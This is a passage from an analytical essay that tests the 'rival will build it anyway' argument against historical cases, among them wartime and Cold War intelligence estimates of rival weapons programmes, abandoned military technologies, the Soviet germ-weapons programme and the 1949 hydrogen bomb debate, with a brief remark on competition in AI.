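Rotblat's story should be treated with some care, partly because he published it four decades after the event. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) calls the familiar version "more complicated than it seems". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat wrote that he easily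 disproved the accusation, but that the head of intelligence still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A 1944 document giving a personal reason would therefore be compatible with his later account. Whatever his full motives were, the argument he described had lost its main premise by the time he left.

### When to check the premise again

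One reading of this history is that the Americans decided correctly, although the premise turned out to be false. The decision could be correct even if Germany was unlikely to succeed. Suppose a German bomb would have done twenty times as much harm as an American one, that being first would have prevented 90% of that harm, and that American work made no difference to whether Germany built a bomb (p = q). The condition from the previous section is then met whenever p, the probability of a German bomb, is above about 6%. Nobody in 1941 could responsibly have put p lower than that. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

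On the other reading, the decision to start was reasonable and the failure came later. The project's leaders had set no point at which they would recheck the premise and stop if it was false. The organised search for a German bomb programme began more than a year after Germany gave up trying to build a bomb, and no decision depended on the answer when Goudsmit found it. By then the factories existed and the project had other purposes. Rotblat thought it obvious that Groves would not end the project as soon as Germany was defeated.

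I think the second reading is right about the later years, but an earlier check might have achieved less than it suggests.

The best evidence was in Strasbourg, which the Allies could not reach before November 1944. A review in 1943 would probably have found that nobody knew what Germany was doing, and with p that uncertain, the case for continuing would still have been strong. A firm rule to stop once the premise proved false would have taken effect only in the last eight months before the first test. Those months still mattered because they included the decision to use the bomb on Japan.

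A review could also have used the Americans' own progress as evidence, without relying on spies. Rotblat reasoned that if the work was taking the Americans so long, with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. The German physicists had made a similar inference about the Americans and got it badly wrong, but Rotblat was reasoning from the richer side to the poorer one. Difficulties that slow down a programme with 120,000 people are likely to defeat one with seventy scientists, whereas a large programme may overcome problems that a small one can't.

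## How estimates of rival weapons programmes go wrong

The Americans who feared a German bomb overestimated their rival. American analysts later overestimated other countries too, but they also missed real programmes, so a government can't fix its estimates by lowering them all.

| Subject | Estimate | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | 1948 and 1949: most probably mid-1953 | Soviet test on 29 August 1949 |
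| Soviet heavy bombers | 1955: perhaps 800 by 1960 | About a hundred ever built |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | 1958: possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962 | At most 25 by the estimate of September 1961; probably only four |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | January 1991: two sites on the American target list | More than twenty sites |
| Iraq's banned weapons | October 2002: chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear programme | No stockpiles, and no nuclear programme since 1991 |
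| Allied nerve agents | 1943: a German adviser thought the Allies probably had them | None |

### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

In July 1955 the Soviet air force displayed a new heavy bomber, the Bison, at its Aviation Day near Moscow. Ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, turned around out of sight and flew past again with eight more, so observers believed they had seen 28. Western analysts projected from that number that the Soviets would have 800 bombers by 1960. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, people later blamed this deception for the "bomber gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. The Soviets closely guarded the details of such programmes, so analysts had little to check the display against.

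Extrapolating from a small sample works only if the sample is typical, and the Soviets had staged this one. Analysts may later have made a similar mistake without being deceived. In July 1956 a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. By one account, analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not knowing that these 30 were the entire fleet. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, says instead that the first U-2 flights exposed the bomber gap within weeks. If so, analysts were slow to revise the official figures. In November 1957 they still expected 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958, and the CIA called for lower figures only the following April, when the Soviet programme seemed to be winding down.

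By then Americans were worrying about missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In a special estimate, which the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* dates to 10 December, analysts expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they judged that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

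What Soviet industry could build was weak evidence of what Soviet leaders intended to build. The first Soviet ICBM took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch and was easy to attack on the ground, so the Soviets built very few and waited for a better one. US analysts often reasoned from capability because they had nothing else. *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) admits that a year earlier they had no firm intelligence on specific Soviet missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) adds that the United States had few well-placed human sources inside the Soviet Union.

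The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by bluffing. In late 1958 his government claimed that its ICBMs were in mass production. A country that is behind has a motive to bluff, but the bluff also makes the commitment premise look true to its opponent, who may then build more. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that suggested there was no missile gap, but he would not publish them because he wanted to protect the secret flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

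The highest forecasts came from the Air Force, whose representatives thought the Soviets might have more than 800 ICBMs by 1963. The Air Force also stood to receive much of the money that a missile gap would justify. When the U-2 photographs showed no large missile force, General Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles were in places the planes had not photographed. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the figure after satellites had photographed much more of the country, but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He expected faster deployment over the next year or two because the Soviets seemed to be testing urgently. An agency whose budget depends on a threat has less reason to look for evidence against it, though none of this proves bad faith.

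Analysts may also lean towards what their superiors already believe. In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, Latham compared secret American reports on the Soviet nuclear arsenal with counts made after the Cold War. More hawkish presidents received higher estimates, and the effect was stronger for longer-term forecasts. He controlled for relations between the superpowers but could not fully rule them out as a cause. The same pressure can also lower estimates. During the Vietnam War, officials undercounted communist guerrillas, and President Johnson tended to treat unwelcome reports as disloyal.

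The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* reports that after 1961 analysts underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade, though by then the Soviet force was much larger.

### A Soviet bomb four years early

American analysts correctly judged that the Soviet Union was committed to building an atomic bomb, but they expected the first one too late. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that forecasts by the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated those dates five days before the Soviet test.

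The American analysts used their own country's programme as a timetable for the Soviet one. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. Counting forward from there, they expected a Soviet bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. But Soviet scientists knew that a bomb could work, which nobody had known in 1942. They also had spies' reports, German specialists and the official history of the Manhattan Project that the American government had published in 1945.

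A second assumption led the analysts to reject good evidence. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, so they expected a shortage to hold the programme back. Then a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only nuclear work used calcium that pure on such a scale, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts worked out that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to support them.

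They did something similar with signs that the Soviets had completed a plutonium extraction plant. In a mid-1949 estimate, later published by the National Security Archive, they suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

The historian Vince Houghton blames the way the government organised the work. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that Groves had central control of intelligence on the German bomb, and that the effort against the Soviet Union lacked anything similar. Steury's figures fit this explanation, since the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

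The error contributed to the government's decision to abolish the office in late 1950. Its analysts had also argued, correctly according to later research, that Soviet threats were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, but this did not save the office. Analysts have a reason to err towards alarm, because a missed threat becomes obvious once the rival tests a bomb, while an invented one may never come to light. If the rival doesn't build a bomb, officials can say that their own preparations deterred it.

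### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

When the United States went to war with Iraq in January 1991, its planners knew of only a small part of the Iraqi nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors discovered the rest after the war. Iraq had been enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb and soon abandoned as wasteful. Western analysts didn't expect anyone to revive it. But Iraq cared less about cost than about avoiding attention, and much of the necessary information was public.

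In October 2002 American intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. They reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion in 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A British inquiry under Lord Butler suggested that analysts may have overreacted to their earlier underestimates.

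Saddam Hussein also had priorities other than sanctions relief, although it seemed natural to assume that a ruler with nothing to hide would cooperate fully with inspectors to get the sanctions on his country lifted. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, the political scientist Alexander Bollfrass says that Iraq's deliberate obfuscation, meant to deter Iran, probably influenced the American assessments. Iraq had also misled inspectors before, so its denials were not very credible.

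How much political pressure contributed is disputed. Latham cites the official American commission's finding that reports reserved for the president were "more alarmist and less nuanced" than other versions. That is hard to explain if the agencies were exaggerating only to persuade the public, though they may have been telling the president what he already believed. The political scientist Robert Jervis put more weight on ordinary errors of reasoning. He thought careful analysts would probably still have concluded that Iraq had banned weapons, but with much less confidence. If he is right, removing the pressure would not have been enough to correct the estimate.

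### A mistake that encouraged restraint

Germany overestimated what the Allies knew about nerve agents. In the late 1930s German chemists discovered tabun and sarin, which are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War, and Germany later made about 12,000 tons of tabun. In 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, an executive at the chemical company IG Farben, about the Allies' chemical weapons. Ambros said that they probably knew about nerve agents too, because work on these compounds had appeared in print. But the Allies learned of tabun only when they captured German munitions in 1945.

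Ambros assumed that foreign chemists had followed the same path as German chemists, much as the CIA's analysts later used the American timetable to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Germany never used its nerve agents in battle, probably partly because it feared retaliation. It is hard to tell how much the false belief that the Allies also had nerve agents added to that fear, since the Allies did have large stocks of mustard gas and the bombers to deliver it.

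Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies also had nerve agents discouraged it from using them, but not from making them. The argument that "a rival will build it anyway" is about whether to build a weapon, and overestimating a rival's programme usually encourages building.

### How often forecasts of proliferation have been right

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often analysts are wrong. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) compared nearly 200 American assessments, from 1957 to 1966, of other countries' nuclear intentions with what happened. Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct.

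The average combines periods of very different accuracy. Figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* imply that analysts were right 49% of the time in 1957–58 and 87% in 1960–66. Only six of the 14 outcomes they treated as certain in the earlier period occurred, compared with 29 of 31 in the later period.

Most of the early errors were false alarms. Analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. All were industrial countries, and Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* notes that early Cold War forecasters thought nuclear weapons would inevitably spread among such countries. Here again, forecasters inferred intent from capability. Miller concludes that analysts improved by learning from their failures. He also considers satellite photography as an explanation, but the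 new satellites were not aimed at the countries where the estimates improved.

In an article for Good Authority, Bollfrass put the accuracy of British and American estimates even higher, at well over 90%, and counted ten times as many underestimates as overestimates since the 1960s. His findings can be reconciled with Miller's false alarms, because those came mostly before 1960 and Bollfrass also counted judgements about how far programmes had progressed. In Miller's later period, too, missed programmes outnumber false alarms, by 13 to 8.

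Expertise also seems to help with longer forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

Bollfrass compared American, British and West German estimates of India's and Argentina's nuclear programmes. Outright overestimates were in the minority, but they were more likely when analysts believed that a country was in a nuclear arms race. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts wrote that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970. India had no such arsenal for another two decades. Yet analysts also missed India's preparations for its first nuclear explosion in 1974, partly because they were focused on China and believed that India would not break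 its agreements with nuclear suppliers. People use the rival argument mainly when they believe they are in a race, which is when Bollfrass found overestimates most likely.

### How far an alarming estimate should raise p

Miller's percentages can be turned into a rough rule for updating p, the chance that the rival builds if we abstain:

| Period | Analysts predicted pursuit, and it happened | Analysts predicted pursuit, and it did not happen |
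|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of the 18 cases of pursuit | 18 of the 25 cases without it |
| 1960–66 | 43 of the 56 cases of pursuit | 8 of the 100 cases without it |

In the first period, analysts were almost as likely to raise an alarm when the country was not seeking a bomb as when it was. A government that began with a 30% probability that the country was seeking one should therefore have raised it only to about 32% after an alarm. With the later record, the same government should have gone from 30% to about 80% after an alarm, and down to about 10% after a reassuring estimate. If building made sense only when that probability was above 50%, the government should have acted on the later alarm and ignored the earlier one, even if analysts had used the same words in both.

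These numbers are only a guide. Analysts assessed West Germany and Japan 20 times each, so the cases are not independent, and most of the countries were not American adversaries. The numbers also don't measure how well analysts predicted dates. In 1948 a government could be almost certain that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb and still be wrong by years about when it would succeed. If our own work is part of the rival's motive, a correct report is better evidence about q, the chance that it builds if we build too, than about p.

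The kind of evidence behind an alarm therefore matters. Photographs worked well for correcting counts of large objects. The bomber estimates began to fall about three years after the air show, and satellite photographs settled the missile question in 1961, nearly four years after the first alarming forecast. But photographs reveal little about intentions. Analysts could not tell from satellite pictures of India's nuclear facilities whether India would decide to build a bomb.

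Defectors and purchases have provided both accurate and misleading evidence. In 1991 an Iraqi defector alerted inspectors to the electromagnetic programme, and a defector also exposed the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme. But another Iraqi defector made up the mobile germ laboratories that featured in the case for war in 2003. The calcium from Bitterfeld was a true sign of a nuclear programme, but the analysts discounted it. In 2002 the CIA emphasised Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which it thought were for enriching uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets.

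Physical evidence provided the most conclusive corrections, but often too late to affect the original decision. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days. Even so, Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that CIA analysts repeated their mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb three days before Truman announced the test. In Iraq, the search teams completed their main report about a year and a half after the invasion.

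Inspections can provide physical evidence without a war. Bollfrass found that estimates tended to be more accurate when the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, made stricter checks. Even inspections limited to declared sites make secret work harder to hide. A government may want an agreement with inspections even if it doubts its rival will comply, because it would learn more about whether the rival is trying to build the weapon at all.

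## Weapons and machines that both sides gave up

A correct report that a rival is trying to build a weapon can go out of date, because the rival may give up. In the 1950s the Soviet Union was working on a nuclear-powered bomber and on radioactive poisons for use in war. It dropped both, and so did the United States. Such cases matter for p, the chance that the rival builds the weapon. They also matter for r, the harm its version would do, because a weapon that doesn't work poses little threat.

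### The nuclear-powered bomber

A bomber driven by a nuclear reactor could in theory stay in the air for days without refuelling. The American military began studying the idea in 1946. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found that nuclear flight was possible but that newer technology would probably make such aircraft obsolete. The Air Force went ahead with the project despite this warning.

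The main difficulty was shielding the crew from the reactor. From July 1955 to March 1957 the Air Force made 47 test flights with a small reactor on board, which never powered the aircraft. Garthoff (2016), who worked at the CIA in the 1950s, writes that Soviet intelligence took one of these flights as a step towards a nuclear bomber. The Soviets then revived their own project, which had been a low priority until then.

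The Americans did have a rival, which they had helped create, but they knew almost nothing about it. In November 1957 their analysts had no positive evidence of Soviet work on nuclear aircraft but assumed that some was probably going on. On 1 December 1958, the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber was already making test flights. The aircraft it described existed, but had ordinary engines and had not yet flown. President Eisenhower told reporters that no intelligence supported the story. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the bomber had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind.

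The report helped the American programme. Its supporters in the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress had already blocked one attempt to cancel it that year. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* recounts that a senator then promised Eisenhower all the money he needed to fly an American nuclear aircraft. Aviation Week's *1958*, a look back at the magazine's own coverage, calls the report an elaborate hoax and says it helped extend funding for a few more years.

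President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. It had cost about $1 billion; Garthoff gives about $7 billion, apparently in 1996 prices. The Soviet test aircraft first flew with a reactor that summer, but again the reactor did not power it. Soviet engineers ran into the same shielding problem, and long-range missiles could now do the bomber's job. The Soviet leadership cancelled its project soon afterwards.

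Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme before he knew what the Soviets would do. Five months later, American analysts still thought the Soviets might have a nuclear aircraft engine by 1963 or 1964. But fifteen years of American failure suggested that the Soviets would struggle too, much as Rotblat had reasoned about the German bomb. Even if the Soviets had succeeded, their aircraft would have added little to the threat from missiles.

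A rival that has given up may want to hide it. In November 1961 the Soviet defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a story that their country had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried out the plan. If the plan had worked, the Americans might have resumed spending on a machine the Soviets had found impractical.

### Radioactive dust

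A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941, an American government committee listed this as a possible military use of fission. Groves worried that the Germans might try it in Normandy, and after the war both the United States and the Soviet Union produced and tested such weapons.

In Kaplan's interview *Death Dust*, Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, who compared the American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes, explain why both faded in the 1950s. The weapons were hard to make and maintain. The Americans had chosen tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity in about four months, so they would have had to keep replacing any stockpile. They had no dedicated plant to make it and gave priority to plutonium for bombs. Military planners also came to see radiological weapons as less useful than nuclear or chemical ones.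 The Soviet programme had more powerful supporters than the American one, but they were gone by 1958.

The Americans knew little about the scale of the Soviet programme, so they were less inclined to spend money on their own programme. Underestimating the rival did them no apparent harm. With a more accurate report, they might have spent more on a weapon that neither side ended up wanting.

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the main elements of a treaty to ban radiological weapons. The negotiations never produced a treaty, partly because some other countries wanted it to also cover attacks on nuclear power stations. Both superpowers had abandoned their programmes some twenty years earlier, so the proposal is weak evidence that rivals can agree to give up something they want. A treaty might still have made it harder for either side to start again. Meyer and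 his co-authors favour reviving the effort because Russia has shown renewed interest in nuclear weapons that maximise contamination.

### Germ weapons against Germany

Britain began serious work on germ weapons in 1940, largely because it feared that Germany would use them. Its scientists tested anthrax bombs on sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed closed to the public for decades, and made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax to drop on German farmland. The United States joined in 1942 with a programme that employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak, far fewer than the Manhattan Project. In 1944 Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the Americans, but the war ended before the American factory had begun to make anthrax.

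Hitler forbade offensive work on germ weapons in 1942. Some German officials wanted to go further, but their research was small in scale and mostly defensive. Historians have not settled why Hitler imposed the ban, but it was not for lack of a rival. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners captured after the invasion of 1941. One officer collected reports of seven Soviet institutes or laboratories working on germ weapons, mostly with anthrax and plague. Some of this information was wrong, but the Soviet programme was real, and Germany still did not try to match it.

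The Allies were therefore wrong about Germany, though Japan did have a large offensive programme and used germ weapons in China. As with the atomic bomb, work continued after the German threat ended, and the United States kept developing germ weapons for another 24 years.

### An airliner that the rivals did build

America's rivals were committed to building a supersonic airliner, and they succeeded. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was soon working on the Tupolev Tu-144. The head of the US Federal Aviation Agency warned President Kennedy that without an American supersonic airliner the country could lose 50,000 jobs as airlines bought foreign aircraft. Kennedy announced an American programme in 1963. By March 1971 the government had spent close to $1 billion, and Congress refused to pay for more because it was worried about the cost, the noise and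 possible damage to the atmosphere.

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. American manufacturers continued to dominate the market with slower aircraft such as the Boeing 747. Airbus, the European competitor that later took much of that market from them, also built subsonic airliners.

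Here p was 1 in the inequality, and the argument failed because r, the harm to the United States from its rivals' success, was close to zero. This judgement relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in 1963 could have foreseen the oil shock ten years later, but the noise problem was already known. The United States also had some influence over the outcome without building anything, because its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flights over its land closed much of the most valuable market to Concorde. A country with many customers may be able to reduce a rival's gains by regulating what it buys or admits.

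### The Soviet germ-weapons programme after 1969

The best historical case against relying on a rival to stop began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced germ weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpiles and converted its facilities. In April 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and other countries, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Britain's original draft included on-site inspection, but the Americans and the Soviets took it out.

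The Soviet leadership, by contrast, had already approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The expanded programme was to use the new techniques of genetic engineering. It grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of which could together begin producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) puts the staff at 65,000. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments still had little reliable information about the programme until the director of a major institute defected to Britain in October 1989.

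This case strongly supports the claim that a rival will build it anyway. The United States stopped unilaterally and in public, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty and then broke it for about twenty years. American restraint may even have made cheating more attractive. Zilinskas lists the likelihood of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the Soviet decision, because secrecy offered the chance to surprise an enemy that had no defence.

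Historians can't fully explain why the Soviets did it. The official records are still closed, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book, lists the programme's motives and intended targets among the open questions. Zilinskas describes several pressures. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, so the programme had institutions and supporters. Its generals believed they were behind the United States and tended to want any new Western military technology. Several former weapons scientists thought China was the likely target.

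Soviet biologists had their own reasons to support a weapons program. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics after decades of political persecution, and he knew that the army had money. By one account, which may be apocryphal, he said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He was using the rival argument, since he could tell the generals that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering for weapons. Several people who knew him said he had no personal interest in germ weapons.

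Many Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a talk in which Leitenberg said they assumed this because they would have cheated themselves. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but may not have told the decision-makers.

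The Americans had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell them that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

The deception's effect is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, because the Soviets might have violated the convention anyway but put more effort into anthrax in response to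 the false reports.

This does not mean that the United States should have kept its germ weapons. The Soviet programme had run alongside the American one for more than 25 years, so there is little reason to think more American work would have stopped it. American germ weapons could not have disabled Soviet ones, and the United States could already threaten retaliation with nuclear weapons. In the inequality, p and q were both close to 1 and k was close to zero, so the term in brackets was also close to zero.

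More American work might also have helped the Soviets. Leitenberg writes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviets apparently copied published details of American weapons. Nixon's decision may have helped the Soviet officials who doubted that germ weapons were useful, although they lost the argument.

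The United States did lack warning. If it had known about the Soviet programme, it could have put more effort into vaccines and detection, which the convention allows. The case supports the no-agreement premise, but only for agreements without inspection. It gives much less support to the conclusion that one should build the weapon.

### The cases people forget

The researcher Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often governments hold back from a technology, because new weapons and broken treaties are more memorable than projects that never got past the design stage. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that rivals built 40 out of 100 feared technologies and dropped the other 60. If people remember 90% of those built and 20% of those dropped, they will remember 36 that were built and 12 that were dropped. Rivals will seem to go ahead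 75% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

Maas also warns against assuming that every abandoned technology was hopeless and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. Some governments stopped because of treaties, public pressure or quarrels between departments. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more investigation. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

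A list of abandoned technologies has a selection problem too, because it leaves out the rivals that carried on. Counting every attempt at one technology reduces this problem. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries have undertaken or considered. Only ten countries are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, so most gave up. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that feared each other most, both succeeded, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a powerful and frightened rival will do.

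### Which reasons could stop a profitable technology

| Reason for stopping | Example | Could it stop something useful and profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| It did not work | Nuclear-powered bomber | No |
| It cost too much | American supersonic airliner | Only while it depends on public money |
| It had little military use | Radiological weapons | No, because civilians would still buy it |
| A law or treaty banned it | Supersonic flight over American land | Yes, if the authorities can catch violators |
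| People feared it | Nuclear power in some countries | Yes, but its makers and users will resist |

In most of these cases, both sides stopped because the technology failed, cost too much or had no military use. Each side could discover these problems from its own work, so neither needed an agreement or even much knowledge of the other. A technology that works and makes money gives neither side these reasons to stop.

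Technical failure may also be temporary. In 1983 the American government began a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", partly in response to a Japanese project to build a new generation of intelligent computers. Both projects fell well short of their aims and ended in the early 1990s. Artificial intelligence later became useful through other methods, and the competition resumed.

According to Maas, it has helped governments hold back on their own when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He considers these conditions weak or absent in AI, where companies can sell each improved model while they work on the next.

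Fear and legal bans have sometimes restrained technologies that people wanted to use or sell. Grace's essay on slowing down AI mentions nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning, and AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, has gathered similar cases. Nuclear power is a weaker counterexample to the rival argument, because Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building more. Human reproductive cloning is a better one, because many countries ban it and nobody is known to have done it. Editing heritable human genes is another. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and China imprisoned him rather than treat his work as a national lead.

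## The hydrogen bomb decision and the cost of waiting

Unlike the nuclear-powered bomber, the hydrogen bomb worked, and neither superpower gave it up. It depends on fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, whereas the bombs of 1945 split heavy ones. American scientists had been considering this bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942, but had given it a low priority. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led to four months of argument in Washington about whether to build the Super as fast as possible.

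The participants argued mostly in secret, but they often put in writing their claims about what the Soviets could do and how much it would matter. Historians also know when each country tested its bombs. This makes the debate the best available case for checking the timing premise.

### What the advisers recommended

The Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, a committee of nine under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, although it estimated a better than even chance that such an effort would produce the weapon within five years. As an alternative, it called for more atomic bombs, including some for use on the battlefield, and research on boosting atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel.

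Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex saying that nobody should ever produce a Super. They wrote that its power had no upper limit and that using it would mean slaughtering a vast number of civilians. They hoped American restraint would set an example, but they also considered what would happen if the Soviets ignored it. They argued that American work on a Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be a "comparably effective" reply.

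In terms of the inequality, the majority claimed that q was no lower than p, and that k, the benefit of being first, was close to zero because atomic bombs already provided deterrence. If they were right, building the Super could not reduce the harm.

The other two members present, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed instead that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test its design and others would very probably detect the preparations or the test. American instruments had detected the Soviet atomic test only weeks earlier. If a country cheated, Fermi and Rabi thought, atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

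Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, point out that the two annexes do not fit together well. A conditional pledge implies that the United States would need a Super if the Soviets built one, which the majority denied, and neither group explained its position on this. The advisers also did not explain why most of them had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 but turned against it just after the Soviet test. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer, at the 1954 hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, said the opposition to the Super had not been unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the majority annex opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

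### The replies

The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman they could not agree.

Lewis Strauss, who was in the minority, sent his colleague Henry Smyth three written questions. Smyth answered "yes" to the first two, whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. The third was whether the United States could then afford not to have one. Smyth answered "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create. He granted the commitment premise but did not accept the conclusion.

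Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the Super, stated his argument in a letter to Fermi in 1945. If the bomb was possible, he wrote, Americans could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years". Such a delay would make the timing premise false unless it was worthless, and Teller didn't say why it would be. In 1949 he was lobbying senators and trying to recruit colleagues, and as late as August 1952 he warned that the Soviets might be far ahead.

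The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less sure of the weapon's military value than their formal replies suggest. At the October meeting their chairman, General Omar Bradley, said that its chief value was "psychological". In November Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's main official for atomic matters, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it. That same month the Chiefs sent their memorandum calling sole Soviet possession "intolerable", and in January 1950 they added that the bomb would reassure allies and strengthen American diplomacy.

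The chemist Harold Urey warned publicly that if the Soviets alone had the Super, they would probably order the United States to surrender. Whether such blackmail would work depended on how much the Super added to the atomic bombs both sides would have anyway.

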